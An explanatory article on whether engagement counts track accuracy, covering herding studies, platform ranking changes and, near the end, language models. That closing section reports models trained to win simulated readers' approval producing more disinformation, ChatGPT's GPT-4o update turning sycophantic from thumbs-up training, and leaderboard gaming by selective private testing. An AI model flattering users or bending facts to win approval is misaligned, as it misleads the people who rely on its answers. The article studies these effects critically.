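The people who spread an error are often not the ones harmed by it. Vosoughi and colleagues mention a false tweet that Barack Obama had been injured in an explosion, which wiped $130 billion off stock values. Investors took that loss, while someone who had retweeted the claim could just delete the retweet.

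Readers react to low quality, including misleading titles, by visiting less. Facebook has pushed down posts with exaggerated titles and similar tricks, and Cunningham reports that in most cases its experiments showed users coming back more in the long run. But the platform bears the loss from such posts, spread over months and over everything it shows, while the person who wrote the exaggerated title keeps the clicks. Operators who track how many people come back may therefore notice a problem that a writer watching her likes won't.

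### Accuracy scores can rise cheaply too

The argument is a little unfair because it compares a count that people can fake with accuracy itself. A site that wanted to reward accuracy would have to score it, and people can game scores too. For example, an author who posts every morning that the bridge is still closed will be right every day until it opens. Hardly anyone will like those posts, so if she can choose her own questions, her accuracy score is easier to raise than her engagement.

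The claim therefore makes sense only for questions that residents want answered. If the site asks everyone whether the bridge will reopen by March, an author can improve her expected score by finding out more. She can also try to influence the result or how it is recorded, as someone may have done with the Paris thermometer, but with a bridge this is much harder than paying €10 for likes.

### Where the claim fails

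The clearest exceptions are jokes and pictures. If the operators want funny posts, a reader knows immediately whether a post has succeeded, and her like measures that about as directly as possible. The second premise also fails, because a joke needn't be true, so an honest comedian has as many to choose from as a dishonest one. Authors could still buy likes, but otherwise they have to be funnier to get more.

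Some factual claims are nearly as easy to judge. A reader can test the answer to a puzzle in a few seconds. Residents of the high street can see from their windows whether it is closed, so they will correct a false report of a closure within minutes.

Sticking to the truth also stops being a handicap when there are many interesting true stories to tell. In the week after a flood, anyone who walks through the town will find more remarkable true stories than they have time to write, which puts them in a similar position to the honest publisher with 40 true headlines.

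Fake reactions matter less where accounts are hard to get. If the operators opened accounts only for residents who brought proof of address to the library, a new account would cost far more than ten cents. An author with a reputation for being wrong also couldn't easily start again under another name, though she could still ask her friends for likes.

The fourth premise is weakest among people who act on what they read. Farmers beside the river may decide whether to move their sheep based on a forecast, and if the field floods, they will remember who told them it would stay dry. If most of those who like posts about the river are farmers, an author who wants their likes next winter has a good reason to check the river gauge before posting.

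## How visible counts influence readers

A farmer who likes a river forecast after seeing that 90 other people have liked it may be reacting to that number as well as to the forecast. A displayed count can therefore rise partly because it is already high. It may affect which posts readers open, like or share, and believe. Each of these effects needs its own evidence, because a reader can open a popular post and not believe it.

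### Learning from others and copying them

Relying on a count is often reasonable. If well-liked posts on a town's website have been right more often than the others, a resident who knows nothing about bridges should trust a well-liked forecast about a bridge a little more. How much more depends on how many of the likes came from people who had judged the post for themselves.

*Herding* means following other people's visible choices, so a high count attracts more reactions. People may do this to fit in or because they assume the others know something. Even when that assumption is sensible, acting on it can make the count less informative. If 40 residents like a forecast after judging it for themselves, and another likes it only because they did, the next reader sees 41 likes, of which only 40 reflect independent judgments.

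Suppose residents vote in turn on whether the bridge will reopen by March, and each can see all the earlier votes. It will not reopen by then. Each resident has heard a rumour that has a two in three chance of being right, and she follows it if the evidence is evenly balanced. The first two rumours happen to be wrong.

| Resident | Her rumour | Earlier votes | Her vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | None | Yes |
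| 2 | Yes | 1 yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | 2 yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | 3 yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | 4 yes | Yes |

The third resident can work out that the first two both heard "yes". Two rumours outweigh one, so she votes yes whatever she heard herself. The fourth knows this, so she learns nothing from the third's vote and is in the same position as the third. So is everyone after her. The vote is unanimous, although most of the five heard the truth and none of them reasoned badly.

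Economists call this an *information cascade*. Under these rules, the residents settle on the wrong answer one time in five, no matter how many vote. If 101 residents voted without seeing one another's votes, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

### An artificial music market

It is hard to tell whether a real hit succeeded because of early luck, because nobody can release the song again under the same conditions. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem by running the same market several times at once. Their website offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a site popular with American teenagers. Participants could listen to any song, rate it and download it.

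Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds," where they could also see how many times earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the participants who couldn't see the counts.

They ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 choosing alone. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, people who saw the counts also saw the songs ranked by downloads. Both times, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose alone, and a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the people choosing alone. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment,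 though this doesn't show how much the counts and the ranking each contributed. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Salganik and colleagues recorded 6,626 downloads across the eight worlds of the first experiment, or about 17 per song in each world. With counts this small, a song that three people happened to download early on would have looked popular for some time.

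For the town site, this means that a post's luck may grow over time. The earlier calculations added luck only once to each post's count, but if likes attract likes, a small amount of early luck can grow into a large amount. In the footballer example, very large strokes of luck made the most-liked posts a poor choice.

### One artificial vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested herding on a live news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly selected 4,049 of 101,281 comments to start with an artificial up-vote and 1,942 to start with an artificial down-vote, and left the rest alone.

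The up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up. If 50 in 1,000 viewers would otherwise have done so, 66 would after the up-vote. The effect accumulated, and comments given the up-vote ended with ratings 25% higher on average. They were also 30% more likely to reach a very high rating, according to MIT News.

Down-votes attracted more down-votes, but they also attracted up-votes from people who seemed to be correcting them, and the two effects cancelled out. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, his summary of the study, Taylor (2013) also asks whether the artificial votes changed people's opinions or only changed who voted. The artificial votes led more people to vote, but he and his co-authors found little sign that they attracted people more inclined to up-vote. They found that up-votes made up a larger share of the votes from the same kinds of users, so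 he concludes that changed opinions explain at least part of the effect.

Readers herded on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT or general news. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. Duncan Watts, who co-wrote the music study, told MIT News that people might have corrected the down-votes because this site was friendly, and wondered whether the same would happen elsewhere.

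The town site has a like button but no downvote, so a member who thinks a post has too many likes can withhold her own but can't cancel someone else's. If someone buys the first few likes for a post, those likes may attract more, as early upvotes did in the experiment, and members can't cast the downvotes that might correct the count.

### Whether early luck lasts

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt thinks researchers have made too much of early luck. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), he argues that a worse option with a lucky start will usually lose its lead. It keeps the lead only if the next person's chance of choosing it is at least as high as the share of earlier people who chose it. If 80% have chosen it, that chance must be at least 80%.

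In his example, only 15% of people would choose the worse option on their own, but by chance 95% of the first group choose it. Each later group chooses it at a rate halfway between that 15% and the overall share so far. The second group chooses it 55% of the time, which brings the overall share down to 75% if the groups are the same size. The third group chooses it 45% of the time, and so on. By this arithmetic, the worse option keeps its overall majority until the seventh group, so stopping an experiment after three or four groups would make the early lead look permanent.

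Van de Rijt found this pattern of correction when he reanalysed six earlier studies. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, people had to say which of three lines matched another. When everyone before them had given the same wrong answer, they repeated it 37% of the time, but this fell to 9% if one person had answered correctly. In an experiment designed to produce information cascades, people relied on their own information more than the theory predicts, which kept mistakes from spreading. In the music market, too, the better songs were still catching up when the experiments ended. He then ran a longer experiment, and the better option won in every trial.

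This is good evidence against the idea that a lucky start usually decides the outcome. But van de Rijt defines the better option as the one most people would choose without seeing others' choices, and he notes that it need not be the more truthful one. If most residents would like a cheerful forecast about the bridge without seeing any counts, self-correction will bring the likes back to that forecast.

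His argument also assumes that people consider the unpopular options. *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that they do on a news site. The researchers asked 204 Americans to pick one of ten articles on each of four political topics, with the articles' positions and like counts assigned at random. Articles with the most likes drew 21% of the clicks, and those with the fewest drew 7.2%. Position mattered about as much, with the top article drawing 17.8% of clicks and the bottom one 7.8%.

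A post with few likes gets fewer readers who might discover that it is good, so it may not catch up with a worse but more-liked post while people are still reading. For example, most people who will ever read a post about tomorrow's road closure read it today.

### Sharing true and false news

*Exposure to Social Engagement Metrics Increases Vulnerability to Misinformation* (Avram, Micallef and colleagues, 2020) came closer to measuring accuracy than the music and comment experiments, which didn't measure it. The study used Fakey, an online game that imitates a social media feed. Over 19 months, about 8,600 people played it and saw about 120,000 articles, half from mainstream sites and half from low-credibility sites. Each article showed a random count of up to a million likes and shares. Players earned points for liking or sharing the mainstream articles and for fact-checking the others.

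The higher the count on a low-credibility article, the more often players liked or shared it (a correlation of 0.97) and the less often they checked it (−0.97). For mainstream articles, the correlations were 0.66 and −0.62. These correlations don't measure how much the rates changed. The researchers sorted the articles into a few groups by count and compared the groups' average rates, using a correlation that considers only their order. A value near 1 means that the rate rose at almost every step from one group to the next, but the increases could be small. The stronger correlations for low-credibility articles therefore don't show that counts swayed players more on those articles than on mainstream ones.

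Avram and colleagues call on platforms to rethink how they display counts. But every article in the game had a count, so the experiment can't show whether players would have done better without one.

In *How many others have shared this?*, Epstein, Lin and colleagues (2022) showed each of 628 Americans a feed of 120 posts and asked which ones they would share. Ninety of the posts were news, drawn from a set in which half the items were true and half were false. Some participants saw random numbers of likes and shares on every post, and the others saw no counts.

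Among people who saw counts, a larger count led to more sharing, and by about the same amount for true and false news. The researchers' regression implies that showing ten shares instead of one raised the chance of sharing a post from about 5.9% to 7.1%. Yet the people who saw counts chose better overall than those who didn't. These are the rates that the regression gives:

| | True news shared | False news shared |
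|---|---|---|
| Without counts | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| With counts | 7.4% | 4.8% |

With equal numbers of true and false posts in the feed, about 54% of the news that people shared was true when they saw no counts, and about 60% when they did. The researchers hadn't expected this, and suggest that the counts, though random, helped people tell true from false by making them pay more attention. As in the music market, showing counts also made it harder to predict which posts would do well.

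The improvement is real but small, and it comes from one experiment in which nobody actually shared anything. The same pattern was weaker for likes and could have been due to chance.

### Believing what others like

In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) asked 1,000 people each to rate 21 political headlines for accuracy and for how likely they would be to share them. Each headline appeared with no engagement counts or with low, medium or high ones. The counts had no significant effect on either rating.

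With about 21,000 ratings, the study would probably have detected a large average effect. But three-quarters of the participants also saw an assessment of each headline, either from ChatGPT or based on a media-bias rating that was sometimes deliberately reversed. These assessments may have drawn attention away from the likes. Hoq and colleagues also suggest that the numbers may have seemed arbitrary outside a familiar platform. They classified the headlines by political leaning, not by whether they were true, so if counts had made people trust true headlines more and false ones less, as one might expect from Epstein and colleagues' results, the two effects could have cancelled out.

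In *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility*, Traberg, Harjani and colleagues (2024) report an experiment in which 7,788 people rated the reliability of headlines. Participants rated false headlines about a quarter of a standard deviation less reliable when they saw counts than when they saw none, and it made no difference whether the counts were high or low. True headlines also lost some credibility, so the counts seem mostly to have made people more suspicious of headlines generally. The researchers had recruited the participants through a website that teaches people about misinformation, and they suspect that the counts made the headlines look like social media posts, which such people distrust.

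Traberg and colleagues also found that participants didn't take likes as a sign of what most people believed. When participants saw what percentage of earlier participants had believed a false headline, they rated it as more reliable if the percentage was high than if it was low. A count's influence therefore depends partly on what it records. *The Misleading count* reports that people shared misinformation less when more users had marked it as misleading, although this comes from an exploratory analysis.

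*The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects* (Stump, Hartmann and Klauer, August 2026) reports an experiment in which the size of a like count affected belief. The 165 participants judged whether obscure statements were true, such as a claim that a beaver can fell more than 200 trees in a year. Half of them saw like counts, either between 500 and 2,000 or between 20,000 and 80,000. For statements they hadn't seen before, the fitted model gives a 57% chance of answering "true" when the count was high and 49% when it was low. For statements they had read earlier in the session, both figures were close to 89%, so repetition had a much larger effect than likes.

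Participants in this study had almost no relevant knowledge, and whether a statement was true had no detectable effect on their answers. Showing or hiding the counts had no overall effect either.

### What the designs can explain

The experiments disagree less than their titles suggest, because some compare large counts with small ones and others compare counts with no counts.

| Experiment | What it measured | Larger against smaller counts | Counts against no counts |
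|---|---|---|---|
| Avram and colleagues | Liking or sharing, and fact-checking | More liking and sharing, less checking | Not tested |
| Epstein and colleagues | Sharing | More sharing of true and false news | Better balance of true over false |
| Traberg and colleagues (largest experiment on likes) | Perceived reliability | No significant difference | Lower for false and true headlines |
| Hoq and colleagues | Perceived accuracy, willingness to share | No significant difference | No significant difference |
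| Stump and colleagues | Judging statements true | More "true" answers | No significant difference |

Avram and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with Epstein and colleagues'. A high count can increase shares of an individual false post even while displaying counts in the feed reduces shares of false posts as a group. Avram and colleagues' result doesn't support the conclusion that removing counts would reduce the spread of false news.

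The size of the numbers may matter too. In the experiment by Epstein and colleagues, a typical post showed about 20 likes and between one and four shares, whereas more than two-thirds of the articles in Fakey had counts above 100. If the effect of size continued at the same rate far beyond the range they tested, a post showing 3,000 shares instead of two would be almost five percentage points more likely to be shared. That increase would be much larger than the drop in sharing of false posts when the feed displayed counts. So displaying counts might help slightly when posts have few likes and shares, but still do harm when a false post goes viral.

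Epstein and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference between their results and Avram's. Fakey prompted players to consider fact-checking every article, and thinking about accuracy is known to change what people share. This may be part of the answer, but it can't explain why Hoq and colleagues found no effect of size, since they also asked about accuracy every time.

Readers' prior knowledge might explain some of the remaining differences. People have opinions about political headlines before they look at the likes, but few have any about beavers. If this is right, counts should influence readers more when they judge a forecast about the bridge, which most residents can't assess themselves, than when they judge a claim about a politician they already dislike. The existing experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

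The five experiments also can't show whether displaying counts makes readers better or worse at telling true from false. Epstein and colleagues found an improvement in what people shared, but nobody has yet shown that it extends to what they believe. The researchers made up the counts in all five experiments, so a high count was no more likely to appear on a true post than on a false one. On the town site, the first likes on a forecast might come from two engineers who have inspected the bridge or from the author's relatives, and herding would add more likes in both cases.

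## What happened when engagement was optimised

Several companies have ranked posts, videos or answers by people's reactions, some of them for years. Engagement usually looks good after a company has optimised it, so judging the result requires another measure of what the company wanted. Most available measures cover satisfaction (whether people valued what they saw) or civility (whether it was angry or hostile). Few cover accuracy, and civility is a poor substitute for it because a platform can become angrier without becoming less truthful.

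### YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time

In 2011, YouTube's software recommended the videos it predicted would get the most clicks, on the theory that people click on what they want to watch. Cristos Goodrow, who ran search and recommendations, describes the result in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight would click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer would then try another video, and each disappointing video still counted as a view.

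On 15 March 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor instead of clicks. Suppose 100 people see two videos in their search results, a misleading one of a man in his living room and one of the real footage. Ten people click on the man and leave after ten seconds, while five click on the real footage and watch for four minutes. The real footage now wins despite getting half as many clicks, because people watched it for 20 minutes in total and the misleading video for less than two.

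Views fell by about 20% in a day, though as many people visited the site as before. By May the average watch time was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier, although the switch may not explain the whole rise. One man rang YouTube to complain that he had given up his job to make videos and could no longer pay his mortgage. Goodrow considered the man's videos misleading.

The switch seems to have been an improvement, but most of the evidence for that is another measure of engagement. When YouTube explained the change in 2012, it treated longer viewing as a sign that people were happier and said this would also increase revenue. Some creators had already tried to adapt, either by shortening their videos so that viewers would finish more of each one or by lengthening them to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither would necessarily help, because the software accounted for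 the whole viewing session.

In a later account of its recommendations, YouTube accepts that watch time is also imperfect, since people sometimes stay up late watching videos they would rather have skipped. It now asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five. A model predicts how everyone else would rate videos, and YouTube checks it against ratings kept out of the training data.

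Even a perfect satisfaction survey wouldn't measure accuracy. YouTube gives the example of a viewer who is very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, it therefore has human evaluators judge videos on criteria that include whether they are misleading or harmful. It uses these judgments to train software that scores other videos. In 2019 YouTube began demoting videos that came close to breaking its rules, including conspiracy theories and other misinformation. The time Americans spent watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they didn't subscribe to then fell by 70%.

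YouTube also reports that these videos are no more engaging than others on average, and that demoting tabloid material increased total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. Outsiders can't easily check such figures. For Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report*, volunteers reported 3,362 videos they regretted watching, and misinformation was among the most frequent complaints. YouTube had recommended the video in 71% of the reports. But recommendations account for much of what people watch on YouTube, so this figure doesn't show that recommended videos are worse than those people find themselves.

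### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would help people interact more with friends and family. Research suggested that this was better for users' well-being than passively watching videos, and he expected the change to reduce the time they spent on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe another motive in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report that draws on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

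Facebook measured "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) with points. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment or reshare earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Before the multipliers were applied, ten people arguing under a post therefore counted as much as 300 people liking it. The news and entertainment site BuzzFeed published a list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. At 30 points each, those shares and comments would have counted as much as 870,000 likes. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, told Facebook that articles on self-care and animals had trouble competing, and that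 his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

The change did much of what Facebook wanted. Time on the site fell, as predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Posts shared by close friends were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. But many users Facebook surveyed in the summer of 2018 felt that the quality of their feeds had gone down.

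Political posts also seem to have become less civil. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to make 80% of its posts negative, up from half. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These accounts have weaknesses, since a party that has become more negative may prefer to blame an algorithm, and BuzzFeed may have had a motive to complain because it had just lost 13% of its traffic. But the accounts came from several countries and are consistent with the points system.

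Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation was unusually common among reshared posts, which the new system favoured. Part of the system promoted posts it predicted people would share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, weakening this part for posts on civic matters and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. These tests are better evidence than the parties' complaints, because Facebook altered one part of the system and observed the effect. Hagey and Horwitz don't report the size of the reduction.

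Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such fixes, proposed extending this one to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced the points as evidence of well-being, but two years later it was judging a proposal to improve the feed by whether it would reduce the points too much.

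In a memo written in anticipation of the press reports, Facebook argued that American polarisation began rising decades before social media existed, and that it has fallen in several countries where social media use is high. These points are a good answer to the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation, but they don't address the narrower charge that the 2018 change rewarded angrier posts.

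### Asking Twitter's users

In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. This makes sense if people engage with what they want to see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked users whether they wanted to see the tweets the algorithm chose for them.

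Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants answered questions about all these tweets in random order. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the latest tweets, in standard deviations.

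| Participants' judgments | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about her own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

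If anger followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the algorithm's average tweet angrier than 68% of the latest tweets. If satisfaction did too, the algorithm's average tweet would be more welcome than 52% of them, a very small gain. For political tweets, satisfaction was lower with the algorithm's choices than with the latest tweets. The audit didn't check whether any of the tweets were true.

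Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each participant from the ten tweets they had said they most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and happier than those in the engagement feed. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other political side. The third feed contained less hostility towards the participant's own side than the engagement feed did, and about as much towards the other side. Participants did not feel significantly better about their political opponents than they did with the engagement feed.

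The drawback may be avoidable. Many tweets had tied scores because participants could only answer yes, no or indifferent. When the researchers broke ties by choosing the less hostile tweet, hostility fell sharply and readers didn't see more from their own side. The researchers also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. A platform could search thousands of tweets and might find civil ones from the other side that the reader would welcome.

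### Whether people come back, and whether they pay

The best argument for ranking by engagement is that it keeps people using a platform. According to Cunningham, experiments have typically found that it raises long-run daily use by 1–9% and time spent by 10–99% compared with a chronological feed. People are unlikely to keep returning to something they find worthless.

However, a chronological feed is a weak baseline, since it selects posts only for being new. If likes are even slightly related to what residents enjoy, ranking the town site by likes should please them more than ranking it by date, but some other ranking might please them much more than either.

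Cunningham also separates low-quality content, such as scams and misleading headlines, from what he calls sensitive content, such as abuse, nudity and hyper-partisan politics. Both tend to get a lot of engagement. Facebook's users tended to come back more after it demoted exaggerated titles, but demoting sensitive content often loses a platform some users. A platform that cared only about keeping its users would therefore have a reason to deal with misleading headlines but little reason to deal with hostility. Political misinformation is often both inaccurate and sensitive, so its effect on retention is hard to predict.

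Willingness to pay is a stricter test of satisfaction than another visit. Yan and Miller (2026), in *Engagement vs. Commitment*, followed the registered readers of a major European newspaper for 40 weeks in the late 2010s. They counted an article as polarising if it took a political side or used emotional us-versus-them language.

Keen readers of politics may both read more polarising articles and be more likely to subscribe, so simply comparing readers would be misleading. Yan and Miller therefore looked at weeks when the newspaper happened to publish more polarising articles on the topics a reader usually followed. They also compared the newspaper's readers in a country holding a federal election with its readers in a neighbouring country where people speak the same language.

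When the newspaper published more polarising articles, readers spent more time on the site but were no more likely to subscribe. During the election, reading such articles made them less likely to subscribe and more likely to cancel. The effect was strongest for articles with us-versus-them language. One extra click on such an article reduced the chance of subscribing that week by an estimated 1.6 percentage points.

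That figure can't describe the average reader, because only 0.63% of readers subscribed in a typical week, and a probability can't fall below zero. It may apply to a group that was unusually likely to subscribe, or the method may exaggerate the effect. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size. The same doubt applies to Yan and Miller's calculation that the lost subscription income was at least 59 times the advertising revenue from the click.

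The newspaper's editors chose stories at weekly meetings and weren't trying to maximise engagement, so the study predicts what they might lose if they began to follow their traffic figures. Its results aren't evidence about accuracy, since an article can take a side, or insult the other one, and still get every fact right.

### Switching the ranking off

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested feeds without engagement ranking on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. For three months, they showed a random group of consenting users the newest posts first. According to Cunningham, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

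The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) gives the effects on what people saw:

| Type of content | Average share on Facebook | Change with chronological feed | Average share on Instagram | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
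| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

On Facebook, the chronological feed would have raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources from about 2.6% to 4.4%, while uncivil posts fell from about 3.2% to 1.8%. The chronological feed was more civil but probably less accurate, to the extent that a source's record predicts the accuracy of its posts. The researchers found no significant change in participants' political knowledge, polarisation or other key attitudes.

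However, the experiment compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that does more than rank posts by engagement. Meta's algorithm also pushes down sources that repeatedly share misinformation. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* attributes the rise in untrustworthy content to the loss of that protection in the chronological feed.

The protection was also stronger than usual for part of the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, which Guess and colleagues hadn't reported. Some of these changes reduced the visibility of untrustworthy news. In a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in this period.

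The criticism seems to shrink the finding without reversing it. If the emergency changes had lowered the usual feed's share by 24% for the whole experiment, that share would have been about 3.4% without them, rather than 2.6%. The chronological feed's 4.4% would still be higher, by a little under 30% instead of 69%. This is only a rough estimate, because the two studies define untrustworthy sources differently and the changes covered only part of the experiment.

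Another experiment from the same project removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This reduced content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, consistent with Facebook's internal memos on reshares. But it also removed more than half of the political news, including a good deal from trustworthy sources, and participants knew less about the news as a result.

Other platforms' algorithms may work quite differently from Facebook's, which in 2020 protected people from some unreliable sources. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on X in which they switched some users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one and others in the opposite direction. Users with the algorithmic feed engaged more, according to Nature Asia, and the algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by traditional news outlets.

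*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five of the many alternatives to ranking posts by engagement or date. The study ran for six months around the 2024 US election, with 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. A browser extension rearranged, replaced or added posts as people scrolled. One version favoured posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another added news from 95 credible outlets.

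Across the five versions, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by an average of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Participants spent only about 20 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, and they spent 19 seconds more on X. But they also reported slightly worse experiences, and the researchers found no effect on how much they knew about the news. A ranking that improves one outcome without reducing engagement may still not improve accuracy.

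### Language models that compete for an audience

On a real platform, it is hard to separate the effect of optimising engagement from the effects of other changes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) isolated that effect in a simulation with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both models wrote social media posts about news articles, sales pitches for products and campaign messages for election candidates.

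For the social media task, training worked as follows:

1. The model read a news article and wrote two posts about it, with some reasoning before each.
2. Twenty simulated readers compared the posts. Each was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing a person with a particular biography.
3. Each reader wrote down its thoughts and chose the post it preferred.
4. The researchers trained the model to produce the post that the majority had chosen, along with the reasoning behind it, and discarded the other one.

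In a second version, which El and Zou call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' written thoughts. The researchers then had each trained model compete with its original version on 1,024 new articles. GPT-4o compared the posts with the articles and flagged disinformation, and human evaluators checked its accuracy.

After training with text feedback, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of their contests against the original model's, and Llama's won 52.4%. The table shows how often GPT-4o flagged each kind of problem before and after this training.

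| Task and problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

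In the paper's abstract, El and Zou report a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media. This figure is for Qwen, whose disinformation rate nearly tripled from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53% while its posts became more popular, though it was still higher than Qwen's. El and Zou don't mention this fall in the abstract.

Rates rose in the other nine comparisons, so Llama's result is an exception. Many of Llama's original errors may have done nothing to attract readers, in which case training on the winning posts would tend to remove them. Pressure to please an audience doesn't always increase falsehood, and its effect may depend on which errors a writer was already making.

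The simulated readers saw only the two posts, not the article, so they could not directly reward accuracy. In one example, a trained model gave a higher death toll than the article had reported. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but the training did not penalise them for ignoring those instructions. Residents who react to a forecast about the bridge are in much the same position as the readers, except that they can wait until March.

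Simulated readers may also prefer different posts than real readers do. El and Zou checked this for Llama's sales pitches, and people chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). They didn't check social media posts this way, where the rise in disinformation was largest.

### Votes for chatbots

Something similar happened with a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it.

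OpenAI (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings were meant to show whether an answer had helped. OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened an existing one that kept flattery in check, but it had made other changes at the same time and couldn't attribute the whole problem to this one. Its usual tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. It has since added such tests to its pre-release checks.

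Flattery can harm accuracy as well as judgment, since a model trained to earn a thumbs-up can be rewarded for confirming whatever the user already believes. But OpenAI didn't publish figures on whether the updated model made more factual errors, so the size of that harm is unknown. The trial also shows why satisfaction is a poor safeguard here, since people who try a flattering model briefly may like it.

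Companies also compete for votes in public. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. The votes produce a ranking that developers cite in their announcements. The ranking is meant to show which models are best, but voters don't have to check whether either answer is right.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, criticised the site for letting some large companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. If all 27 were equally good and luck moved each score by about 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high, for the same reason that the town site's most-liked posts tend to be worse than their counts suggest.

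Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation, which reached second place. The public version later ranked 32nd. The votes showed that people enjoyed the tuned model's answers, but anyone who used its ranking to judge the public version would have been badly misled.

The site's operators disputed parts of the paper, several of whose authors worked for Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard. Some of the luck in a private test should also fade as visitors cast new votes after a model's release. But the operators had already said that Meta should have made it clearer that its model was customised, and updated their policies. They have since changed the default ranking to one that adjusts for the length and formatting of answers. This stops a model from gaining votes just by writing longer answers with more headings and bullet points, though it can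 still gain them with a confident answer that is wrong.

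## Hiding counts and rankings

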